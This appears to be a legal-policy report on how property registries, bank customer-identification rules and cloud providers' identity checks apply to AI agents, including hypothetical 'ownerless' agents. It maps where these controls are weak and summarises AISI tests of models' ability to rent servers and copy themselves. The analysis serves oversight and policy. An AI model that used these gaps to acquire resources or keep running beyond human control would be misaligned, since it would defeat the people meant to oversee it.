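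A trustee can also hold land for someone else's benefit. The trustee is named on the deed, pays the taxes and answers to the courts. An AI agent could not be an ordinary beneficiary, because a private trust generally needs a beneficiary with standing to enforce it. Many American states allow trusts for a purpose, with a person appointed to see that the trustee carries it out. Maintaining a building full of servers might qualify as such a purpose. English law permits few purpose trusts apart from charitable ones.

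Under both arrangements, a legal person holds the land and can refuse to do what the agent wants. If a trustee ignored Juniper's messages and rented the building to a furniture shop, the person appointed to enforce the trust could object, but Juniper could not.

### Who is behind the owner

A company's name on a title doesn't reveal who benefits from the land. Disclosure rules try to identify the beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control the company.

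Companies House, the UK's company registry, runs the Register of Overseas Entities, which Parliament created in 2022. A foreign company that wants to own land in the UK must first identify its beneficial owners, including anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of its shares or votes or has significant influence or control over it. A professional supervised in the UK must verify the information, and the company must update it every year. HM Land Registry will not register the company as the owner of a freehold, or of a lease granted for more than seven years, unless the company has a valid registration number from Companies House.

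A company may report that it has no beneficial owner it can identify, but it must then register details of its managing officers, such as its directors, which gives the authorities somebody to contact. A foreign company run by an AI system could therefore own English land if it had legal personality in its home country and accurately disclosed its officers.

In August 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued a rule on homes that companies and trusts buy without a mortgage, because the Treasury considers such purchases a high risk for money laundering. The rule required the professionals who handle the closing to report the property, the seller, the buying company or trust, and its beneficial owners. Greenberg Traurig's *Compliance Deadline Approaches for FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Reporting Requirements* notes an exemption for transfers that involve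 no such professional.

FinCEN's residential real estate rule took effect on 1 March 2026. A federal judge in Florida had upheld it in February, but on 19 March Judge Kernodle, in Texas, struck it down nationwide. FinCEN had based the rule on its power to require reports of suspicious transactions. LTAMS's *FinCEN Appeals Ruling Against Residential Real Estate Rule in Texas* quotes Kernodle's objection that some criminals' use of cash purchases does not make every such purchase suspicious. If it did, nearly any kind of transaction would be suspicious.

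FinCEN appealed in May. The insurer that lost in Florida had appealed too, and ALTA's *Brief of Amicus Curiae American Land Title Association* (2026) supported the insurer in August. McDermott (2026) reported that month that compliance remained on pause. Neither appeals court appears to have ruled by early December, so for now nobody has to file these reports.

Another American source of ownership information has largely disappeared. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to make companies tell FinCEN who owns them, but a final rule of August 2026 permanently exempts companies formed in the United States (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). According to Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026), 99.9 per cent of companies are now exempt.

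Even if the appeals revive the American residential rule, it will be weaker than the British register. A foreign company that isn't on the British register cannot become the legal owner of land there. Under the American rule, the company gets title whether or not anyone files the report meant for investigators.

### Why land is hard to hold informally

Land stays where the local authorities can find it, unlike cryptocurrency, which an agent with the key to the wallet can send abroad in minutes. The authorities also expect somebody to pay tax on the land.

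People have tested whether a landowner must be a legal person by deeding land to God. In 1864, Peter Armstrong, who led a religious community in Pennsylvania, deeded land to "Almighty God" and His heirs. According to *History of Celestia*, he assumed that this would exempt the land from property tax. The county disagreed and demanded the unpaid tax. When nobody paid, it sold the land to Armstrong's son in 1876, according to ExplorePAHistory's *Celestia*.

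A century later, the folk singer Lou Gottlieb deeded his 30-acre California ranch to God and opened it to a commune. When the county took him to court over health and safety violations, he replied that the mess was God's problem, Time reported. The court was "unconvinced", according to a 1986 newspaper article quoted by the Sonoma State University Library. A seller who deeded land to an AI agent could be in Gottlieb's position, because a void deed would leave her still owning the land, owing the taxes and responsible for any dangerous building on it.

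An informal arrangement can still last for years. Armstrong's community stayed on its land for twelve years between the deed and the tax sale, and an AI agent with money could pay the tax each year, hire a caretaker and fit electronic locks. But if a stranger moved into the building, a court would not order the stranger out at Juniper's request, though Juniper could change the door code. If the legal owner or her heirs wanted the building back, they could sue to remove the caretaker, as Quinn's daughters sued to remove Minshall.

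The requirement that a registered owner be a legal person matters little to an agent that runs on rented computers, because it can buy capacity in somebody else's building without acquiring any right to the site. An agent that wanted its own laboratory or data centre would need a company or a person to hold the property for it. Leasing the site would not avoid the problem, because a tenant must be a legal person too.

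## Bank accounts: customer identification rules

A company that holds a building on an AI agent's behalf also needs a bank account, at least to pay taxes. American banks must identify each customer, and the customer must be a person or company, so an AI agent cannot open an account in its own name. The rules are much less restrictive once a person or company has opened the account, because they generally do not require the bank to know who or what operates it from day to day.

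### Who counts as a customer

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 required banks to check their customers' identities. FinCEN and the banking regulators wrote the detailed rule in 2003. The current text is *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Every bank must have a written customer identification program, with procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

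A customer is "a person that opens a new account", according to FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions*. The definition of "person" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1010—General Provisions* (2024) lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts and various groups, and ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". An AI agent has no legal personality, so it falls outside the definition. The last phrase makes the definition depend on other law. If a state made AI agents legal persons, a bank could arguably accept one as a customer without a change to FinCEN's rule, provided the agent could supply the required information.

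The definition of "customer" also covers an individual who opens an account for a minor, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club". Though written with clubs in mind, this wording could fit someone who opens an account for an AI agent to use. The bank would then identify that person as its customer, as it does a club treasurer who opens an account. A club's money belongs to its members, but the agent would gain no right to the money in its account, which would presumably belong to the person who opened it or to whoever supplied the funds.

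Customer identification rules exclude an AI agent because it isn't a person, not because it lacks legal capacity. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* discusses banks that send employees into elementary schools so that pupils can open savings accounts. Each pupil who opens one is the bank's customer, and the bank can verify her identity by asking her teacher. Because she is a person, a ten-year-old can be a bank customer in her own right even though she could not bind herself to a mortgage.

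Under the same guidance, someone who uses a power of attorney to open an account for a competent adult is "merely an agent", and the customer is the named owner. By the same reasoning, if the wedding photographer's AI agent fills in a bank's application form for her, she is the customer.

### Four pieces of information

Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth. A company's address must be a physical location, such as its main place of business. American customers give a taxpayer number, while foreign customers can give the number of a passport or similar government document. A foreign business with no identification number must produce official proof that it exists.

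Juniper, the AI agent that tried to buy land, could give a bank a name and perhaps the street address of a data centre, but it would have trouble getting a taxpayer number. A business that applies to the Internal Revenue Service for one must normally name a human being as the responsible party. Even a genuine number would not make Juniper a legal person, as Minshall's unregistered business in Wyoming shows.

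The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after opening the account. It can examine documents, such as a driver's licence or a company's certified articles of incorporation. It can also contact the customer, compare the information with a credit agency's records or a public database, or check references with other banks. The program must provide for customers who never appear in person, so a bank can lawfully open an account for somebody it has dealt with only through a website. Forged and borrowed identities remain a weakness. FinCEN said in 2024 that 42 per cent of the reports financial institutions filed in 2021 related to identity.

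If the checks fail, the bank's procedures determine when to refuse or close the account, what the customer may do in the meantime, and when to file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to FinCEN. Because the rule places all these duties on the bank and sets no penalty for the applicant, it works even against an agent with no owner. Other laws do punish people who lie to banks.

Regulators enforce these duties. Financial Services Perspectives describes an April 2026 consent order that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, issued against a savings association in the Northeast after finding deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering program. A bank may face such an order if it accepts too many doubtful applicants, but it loses only a little business by turning one away.

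### Why banks don't have to check who operates an account

In July 2002, FinCEN and the regulators first proposed that banks treat every signatory, meaning anyone entitled to sign on the account, as a customer whose identity they had to verify. The agencies received about five hundred comments, and FinCEN's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003) summarises the objections. Commenters objected that a business account might have many signatories, who change over time and are rarely present when the company opens the account. Many are employees who would have to give personal details to their employer's bank. Credit card banks added that the check would not reveal who was using the account, because anyone can use another person's card by telephone or online without being a signatory.

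The agencies dropped the requirement because they concluded that checking every signatory could distract banks from the customers most likely to be hiding their identities. Under the final rule, a bank must seek information about the people who control a company's account only when it judges the account risky enough and cannot verify the company in other ways. A bank generally doesn't have to identify a trust's beneficiaries, because the trust is the customer.

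This was a sensible compromise when the unidentified operator was usually a bookkeeper. If something went wrong, her employer could identify her and prosecutors could charge her. Software that logs in with a company's password might be working for the company or for an intruder, or it might still be running after everyone who knew about it has left. The bank's identification file is the same in each case. But the card issuers' objection still applies, because even a verified list of authorised operators does not prove which of them sent a payment.

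### The human being a company must name

A company's registration documents show that it exists but may contain little about who runs it. Since 2018, banks have also had to identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open accounts. eCFR's *§ 1010.230 Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* sets two tests. The first covers each individual, "if any", who directly or indirectly owns at least 25 per cent of the company. The second covers a single individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" it, such as a chief executive or someone who regularly performs similar functions.

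FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2018) gives an example of indirect ownership in which Company A and Company B each own half of the customer. Allan owns 60 per cent of A and Betty owns 40 per cent. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of B. Allan's indirect share of the customer is 60 per cent of one half, or 30 per cent. Betty has 20 per cent through A and 16⅔ per cent through B, for a total of 36⅔ per cent. Carl and Diane have only 16⅔ per cent each, so the bank must identify Allan and Betty but not Carl or Diane.

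Some companies have nobody to name under the ownership test. Five equal shareholders would hold only 20 per cent each, and the rule exempts nonprofit corporations from the test. But the control test omits the words "if any" and applies to nonprofits too, so every company the rule covers must name one human being who helps to run it. The bank account in the Manfred case, which concerns an AI-run company, is therefore no evidence that a bank accepted software as its customer.

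The person opening the account certifies the information to the best of his knowledge. The bank must verify the identities of the people he names, and may use photocopies of their identity documents to do so. It may rely on what he says about their roles in the company unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on his statements. FinCEN confirms in its answers that a bank need not investigate the ownership structure independently.

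A translation company might name its founder as the person in control while an AI system chooses the clients, sets the prices and pays the suppliers. If she supervises the system and can overrule it, she probably meets the test, since chief executives also delegate most decisions. If she has no real responsibility for the company, the certification is wrong. The bank usually can't tell from her passport which is the case. A bank that reasonably suspects evasion should consider refusing to open the account, closing it or reporting the customer.

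The rule has exemptions, but they would do little to help an AI-run company. Publicly traded companies and regulated financial institutions don't have to name beneficial owners, partly because other regulators already supervise them. Some narrow forms of credit are also exempt, such as an equipment loan that the lender pays directly to the seller. The credit exemption doesn't apply if the account can pay third parties or receive payments from them, which is mainly why an AI agent would want an account.

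### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In June and July 2025, American regulators made these checks less repetitive by allowing banks to obtain a customer's taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer, as the law firm Venable explains in *Federal Regulators Propose Major Reforms to AML Requirements* (2026). The bank still needs the number.

A FinCEN order of 13 February 2026 matters more for AI-run companies. Banks previously had to identify a company's beneficial owners each time it opened another account, although the company could confirm that its earlier answers were still correct. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), banks now have to identify them only when the company opens its first account, when facts arise that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures require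 it.

If the translation company's founder leaves and nobody replaces her, the company may now be able to open a second account without confirming who is in control. In *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale welcomes the change, arguing that collecting the same information repeatedly has little value and annoys customers. That is true of most companies, but under the old rule, a company with no human manager left needed somebody to certify that it still had one each time it opened an account.

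On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed to make this relief a permanent part of the rule. The proposal would also confirm that banks may ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. It would stop banks from accepting individual taxpayer identification numbers, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get Social Security numbers, as substitutes. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, supports the proposal as a way to let banks concentrate on the greatest threats. These changes concern how banks identify human beings, and a company would still have to name a human being who controls it.

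Banks' files also matter more now because the government collects less information itself. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, noted in September that FinCEN was preparing new duties for banks even as the administration eliminated most company ownership reporting. The certificate that a company formed in the United States gave its bank may now be the only record of its beneficial owners that federal rules require anyone to keep.

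### The European Union from July 2027

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, will replace much of the national law on customer identification with a single set of rules. It prohibits anonymous accounts and requires banks to identify customers and their beneficial owners. For an individual, the required details include name, date and place of birth, nationality and usual residence.

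Like the American rule, the regulation generally sets the ownership threshold at 25 per cent, but it also covers people who control a company in other ways. If a bank cannot identify any beneficial owner after exhausting all possible means, it must record that fact and identify the company's senior managing officials. An AI-run company would have to name human managers under either system.

The European rules differ more on who operates the account. A bank must verify the identity and authority of any person claiming to act for the customer. American regulators rejected a similar requirement for signatories in 2003. An AI agent is not a person, so a bank could read the European provision as not requiring it to identify the agent. It could identify only the employee who gives the agent access, or treat the agent's instructions as coming directly from the customer and identify nobody else.

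European banks must also update customer information at least once a year for high-risk customers and every five years for everyone else. If an AI agent kept using its owner's account after her death, the bank should therefore discover the problem within five years, even if every payment looked normal. American banks update customer information according to risk, with no fixed interval.

The penalties again fall on the institution. An accompanying directive requires member states to set maximum fines for banks of at least €10 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover for serious, repeated or systematic breaches. A bank that cannot complete its checks must refuse the customer or end the relationship.

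### Accounts sold for AI agents

Some companies now advertise accounts for AI agents. In 2026, Meow, an American financial technology company that offers business accounts through partner banks, began letting AI agents carry out the steps of an account application. Under the American rule, this can change who does the paperwork but not who can hold the account.

If an agent applies for an account for the translation company, the company is the customer. The partner bank needs the company's name, address and taxpayer number, and the name of a human who controls it. The rule requires "the individual opening the account" to certify the beneficial owners, and in these regulations an individual is a human being. An agent can gather the documents and complete the form, but a human must certify the answers. An agent without an owner would have no company to name as the customer and no human to certify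 the form.

Ant International, a payments group based in Singapore, launched an account for AI agents in September 2026. American law may not apply to it, but most countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. These require financial firms to identify each customer and its beneficial owner, and to verify the identity and authority of anyone acting for the customer. Singapore's rules for banks define a customer as a natural person, a legal person or a legal arrangement such as a trust. Under such rules, an account belongs to the person or business that signs up, whatever the provider calls the agent that uses it.

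A business could still use these products to limit its losses. It could give an agent an account containing $500 instead of access to its main account, so a mistake costs at most $500. It could also set a daily limit, allow payments only to certain suppliers, and shut off the agent without disrupting the business's other payments. But all these protections benefit the account holder, who can close the account and keep whatever the agent earned.

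### When a bank keeps agents out

A customer's right to an account does not guarantee that her AI agent can use it. In October 2026, large American banks restricted access by AI agents that other companies supply. The customer identification rule did not require this, because the customers had already proved who they were. Banks have other reasons to worry, since they may have to refund stolen money and a login by a customer's agent can look much like a login by a thief.

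Such restrictions affect agents with owners as much as agents without them. A photographer who wants an agent to pay her suppliers may have to use her bank's own tools or move to a bank that allows outside agents. The restrictions also give the bank an advantage over companies that might otherwise come between it and its customers, so safety may not be the bank's only motive.

Some terms of service instead make customers liable for whatever their agents do. In the United States, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, limits such terms. It caps a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers if she reports them in time, and a bank cannot remove this protection by contract. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft generally loses no more than $50.

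It is hard to decide when an agent's payment is unauthorised. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. If the agent is only the consumer's tool, no other person started the transfer, so she probably bears the loss. If the company that runs the agent counts as the other person, she may still bear it, because a consumer who gives somebody her card or password is responsible for that person's transfers, even those that exceed her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

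The result could be different if a criminal tricks the agent into sending him money. The customer can argue that the criminal started the transfer and that she never gave him access. The bank can reply that the instruction came from software she had chosen to trust. The text of Regulation E does not settle which argument is correct.

Businesses have less protection. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in some form, a business is generally bound by a payment order if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank and the business had agreed on. An agent with valid credentials would normally pass that procedure. The business would then have to recover the money from the recipient or the agent's provider.

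### "Know your agent"

Several companies and researchers have proposed "know your agent" checks on the software itself. The name imitates "know your customer", but most proposals would add to existing customer identification checks rather than replace them. Their main purpose is to let a bank or shop establish which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, describes one way to do this with digital credentials. One credential identifies the user and a second identifies the agent. The user issues a third, which records what she has authorised the agent to do. Suppose the photographer lets an agent spend up to $9,000 on storage equipment before Friday. A bank could then reject a request for $12,000, or one made on Saturday, without working out what she meant.

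Payment companies have proposed similar systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records of what a user asked for and what she agreed to buy. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol a month later to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated traffic. Signed instructions would supply evidence missing from many disputes over mistaken purchases. They would also help banks distinguish a customer's assistant from an intruder, which could make a general ban on outside agents unnecessary.

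A credential gives less information about what happens after it is issued. It can show that the photographer authorised an agent in January, but not that she is still alive in June or that nobody has taken over the agent since. Short expiry dates, like those in the register that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes, reduce this problem.

The proposals would make it easier to exclude ownerless agents, because nobody could issue or renew their credentials, but only businesses that require credentials would exclude them this way. The proposals would also create risks for everyone else, because whoever approves agents could favour its own products, and a record of every instruction would reveal a great deal about the user. Banks would probably have to accept credentials from many providers before the system was much use to customers.

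### Monitoring after the account is open

Banks must keep monitoring customers after the first checks to identify and report suspicious transactions, under the rule on their compliance programs, also in the eCFR. They must also update customer information, including information about beneficial owners, according to risk. According to a FinCEN (2026) fact sheet, broader reforms proposed in April would keep ongoing customer due diligence among a program's core requirements and separate criticism of a program's design from criticism of how the bank operates it.

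A bank generally has to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, even if it does not know that a crime has occurred. One ground for a report is that the transaction is unusual for that customer and the bank, after looking into it, knows of no reasonable explanation. By monitoring whether the account's activity fits what it knows about the customer, the bank can catch some problems that the identity check missed.

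Suppose the photographer dies, and her AI agent keeps collecting licence fees for her pictures and paying $300 a month for storage. The payments are the same as before, so they would not alert the bank. If the agent starts spending $20,000 a month on computing time, with money from customers who have no connection with photography, the bank has a reason to ask questions. The agent might answer an email convincingly, but the bank can ask to see the customer in person or request new documents.

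The bank may also learn of the death from her family or from official records. American commercial law lets it keep paying cheques until it knows of a customer's death and has had a reasonable chance to act on it. After that, the account belongs to her estate and the executor can take control of the money. The agent's passwords may still work for a few days, but the agent has no right to object when the bank cancels them.

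Looking for signs of automation would be a poor way to find ownerless agents. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which AI agents operate 200,000 for identified customers and agents that have lost their owners operate another 100. A perfect detector of automated activity would flag 200,100 accounts, but only about one in 2,000 of those would belong to an ownerless agent. The problem will grow as more customers use agents. An unexplained change in the source of an account's money is more useful evidence, as is a customer whom nobody can reach.

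Monitoring also depends on how much a bank chooses to spend on it. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges related to money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. If somebody had opened an account at such a bank for an ownerless agent, the agent might have operated for years without attracting attention.

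Cryptocurrency exchanges already have comparable duties. In June, FinCEN (2026) and the banking regulators proposed requiring customer identification programs from stablecoin issuers, which create digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. All these firms must keep reports of suspicious activity confidential, even from the customer, so an agent's payments could stop without explanation. A human customer could complain to a regulator or sue for her balance, but if the agent has no owner, the money stays where it is until someone with a legal claim to it comes forward.

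## Cloud and computing accounts: identity checks by providers

An AI agent needs a computer to run on, and most agents run on rented machines. No general law in the United States now requires cloud providers to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but appears never to have finalized it. The checks that American providers make are mostly voluntary, and providers often use them to make sure they get paid.

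### Where the 2024 proposal came from

Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer infrastructure as a service, which means they rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers can install the software they choose. A customer can rent a server in minutes and give it up an hour later, which is useful to both startups and hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes foreign hackers who use American servers to spy or steal data and then quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not keep track of their customers' identities, so investigators who demand the resellers' records learn little.

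President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, called for further rules. Providers would have to make their foreign resellers carry out the same checks, and report any foreign customer who used their machines to train certain powerful AI models. The department proposed a single rule to implement both orders.

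### What providers would have had to ask

Under the proposal, a provider would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the account. A company would also have had to name its beneficial owners. The department left out national identification numbers, which it thought too burdensome to verify. The provider would then have checked the information to the same "reasonable belief" standard as a bank. Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared the plan to the financial industry's identification programs in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

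The duty to verify covered only foreign customers, but a provider would have had to ask every customer enough to tell whether they were "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under American law and anyone located in the country. The provider could not rely on the customer's statement alone. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons, the rest of the identification rule did not apply.

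Suppose Juniper, the AI agent with no principal, had applied for a $40-a-month server under this rule. The proposal defined a person as an individual or an entity, and an individual as a natural person, so Juniper would have been neither a foreign person nor an American one. If Juniper had answered truthfully, the provider could not have formed a belief about who its customer was. The proposal would have required each provider to have written procedures for that situation, as banks must, but it left most of the detail to the provider. A lenient provider might have let Juniper use the server temporarily under closer monitoring.

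An AI-run company might have found the cloud rule easier to satisfy than the bank rule. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it, but did not require every company to have one. An American company with many small shareholders and no human in charge arguably has no beneficial owners, and therefore no foreign ones, so the provider could have ended its checks there. A bank would have required the name of one human who helps run the company.

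Providers could also have avoided the identity checks by setting up an approved program to detect abuse. Under such a program, they would have looked for warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and set out how to respond. Monitoring account activity is a good way to catch an agent that attacks other computers, whether or not it has an owner, but it would probably miss an ownerless agent that runs a harmless website and pays its bills.

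### Reports on large training runs

The proposal's reporting duty concerned AI models that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software. A provider would have had to report a deal within 15 days of knowing, or having reason to believe, that a foreign person could use the deal to train such a model. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of calculations, the expected dates of the training run and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and provides part of the investment as computing credits. The investor would have had to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the credits would be used to train such a model.

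The department planned to set the technical threshold in later rules. Any threshold aimed at large models would have excluded most agents, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. The duty might have applied to an agent that tried to train a powerful successor, but only if it did so for a foreign person. As worded, the duty would not have covered a training run by an agent with no principal.

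### Objections and support

Industry groups criticized the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote that it had "a number of fatal flaws" and would harm companies and users who value their privacy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly, especially for small businesses, and ineffective against abuse on a large scale. It asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and encourage good security practices instead. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF agreed with the aim but argued that the proposed solutions would not work.

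The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would be affected. The lower figure included a core group of providers, and the higher one added every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most of them probably didn't resell cloud services. Nearly all the resellers had 500 or fewer employees.

Identity records are useful even if they don't stop every impostor. Most customers are honest, and if an honest customer's AI agent begins to cause trouble after she has forgotten about it, the provider needs to know whom to call. When the department first asked for views in 2021, some commenters said that hackers were skilled enough to avoid identity checks. That is a serious objection if the purpose is to stop professional criminals, who can use stolen identities.

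In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the identity checks as an important step, despite their limitations. They wanted the department to hold back the AI provisions until allied countries had adopted complementary rules. Otherwise, a foreign company that wanted to avoid a report could presumably train its model on servers in another country.

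### The rule's fate

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, lists it as not enacted.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Executive Order 13984, which he had signed himself, remained in force, so the department could still revive the basic identity checks without a new order.

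American sanctions law forbids cloud providers from serving certain people and countries, so large providers have good reason to screen names. American courts can also order a provider to hand over the customer records it holds. Neither requirement creates a general duty to identify each customer.

India went further in 2022, when its computer emergency response team ordered cloud and virtual-server providers to record customers' validated names and addresses and keep them for at least five years. The order also covered virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and several VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India. A customer who objects to one country's rules can often rent a server in another.

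### Renting controlled chips from abroad

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a company in China may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that, for nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that supplying computing power is not an export. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has no authority to require a licence for remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, says more cautiously that the export controls "do not clearly reach" chips rented this way.

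The House of Representatives passed a bill to change this on 12 January 2026. Its stated purpose is to bring remote access under the 2018 export control law (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins, the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it at the end of July as still moving through Congress, and it appears not to have become law since. IAPS considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

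The bill would let the government require licences for some remote users. Providers would need to know who and where a customer is to tell whether the customer needs a licence, though the bill would not directly order them to identify everyone. An agent trying to use hundreds of advanced chips would therefore probably face more questions. The bill would affect an agent on an ordinary server much less, because such a server contains no controlled chips.

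A separate draft rule would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

### What large clouds require by contract

Providers told the Commerce Department in 2021 that the information they collected varied, but that they normally required an email address and a payment method. Amazon Web Services asks for both, and anyone who accepts its customer agreement must state that they can legally make contracts or have authority to bind the company they represent. Google also requires anyone who signs up on behalf of a company to have authority to do so, and has told applicants for free trials that it asks for a credit card to make sure they aren't robots. Microsoft asks for a phone number and a card when someone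 opens a free Azure account, and does not accept prepaid cards.

Juniper could not truthfully say that it was able to make contracts. If it said so falsely, Amazon could close the account after discovering this, but would have nobody to sue for the false statement. The condition is useful mainly against people, because it stops a customer from claiming later that she had no authority to sign for her employer. The agreement also makes her responsible for most of what happens under the account, including what her AI agent does.

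The payment card is probably a stronger identity check than the customer's promise. A bank has normally identified the cardholder or her employer, so a cloud provider that accepts only cards can rely on the bank's check instead of making its own. The provider's main concern is getting paid, since large clouds usually charge for usage after the fact. A customer who started 100 servers at $2 an hour each and disappeared after 30 days would leave $144,000 unpaid. This risk is one reason clouds limit how much a new account can use, especially of the most powerful chips, until the customer asks for more.

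A provider that takes payment in advance has less reason to care who is paying. If it accepts cryptocurrency, the payment may not involve a bank.

### Identity checks at AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI models check some users more carefully than cloud providers do. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a person's government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by businesses based in countries where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, even if the companies themselves operated elsewhere.

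These checks can affect any agent that depends on a closed model, which stays on the developer's or a partner's servers. If the developer closes the account, the agent can no longer use the model. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a rented server without an account with its developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer's identity check can therefore keep an agent from using the newest closed models, but the agent can use open-weight models of similar ability within months.

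### Accounts that an agent can open

Since April 2026, an AI agent has been able to open an account with Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and software, on behalf of a human user. Cloudflare designed the process with the payments company Stripe (Cloudflare, 2026). The user signs in to Stripe and asks her agent to build, say, an online booking page. The agent chooses the services it needs from a catalogue. Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare, which creates an account if there isn't already one under her email address. The agent can then buy a web address and put the page online.

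The user must accept Cloudflare's terms herself, and may have to approve some steps or add a payment method. Stripe gives Cloudflare a token to charge, so the agent never sees her card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month per provider, so an agent that used five providers could spend $500 a month.

As with the bank accounts marketed for AI agents, the customer is the person who signed in and accepted the terms. Cloudflare describes no check of identity documents, so the process establishes nothing about the user beyond what Stripe already knows. Cloudflare invites any other platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's place. Some of these platforms may have little more than a user's email address, so an account opened through one would reveal less about who is responsible for the agent.

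An ownerless agent could not properly use the service, because no human would be there to accept the terms. But an agent that lost its owner after the account was opened could keep using it for as long as the payments went through, since an existing account normally requires no further human step.

### How AI systems have fared in tests

In 2025, *RepliBench*, a set of tests from AISI, found that AI models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. The latest published update, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, gave results for 11 of the tests, covering several skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025.

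These tasks were simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. The results are also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so identity checks may now give them less trouble.

### Banks and clouds compared

An American bank breaks the law if it opens an account without trying to identify the customer, even if the customer turns out to be honest. Cloud providers generally have no legal duty to check identity, but they can break the law by serving someone they are barred from serving, such as a person under sanctions.

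The bank rule covers banks and credit unions of all sizes, so an applicant who fails the checks at one should face similar checks at the next. Amazon's terms, by contrast, don't bind other cloud providers, which can be as small as one person with a few machines in a rented room. The 2024 proposal would have covered small American providers and resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers or foreign companies that used their own equipment abroad.

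Penalties differ just as much. A bank can lose billions of dollars in penalties, as TD Bank did. Without the proposed rule, a provider that doesn't ask who its customers are mainly risks unpaid bills and complaints about what they do. Under the rule, it could have faced a civil penalty for each violation of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

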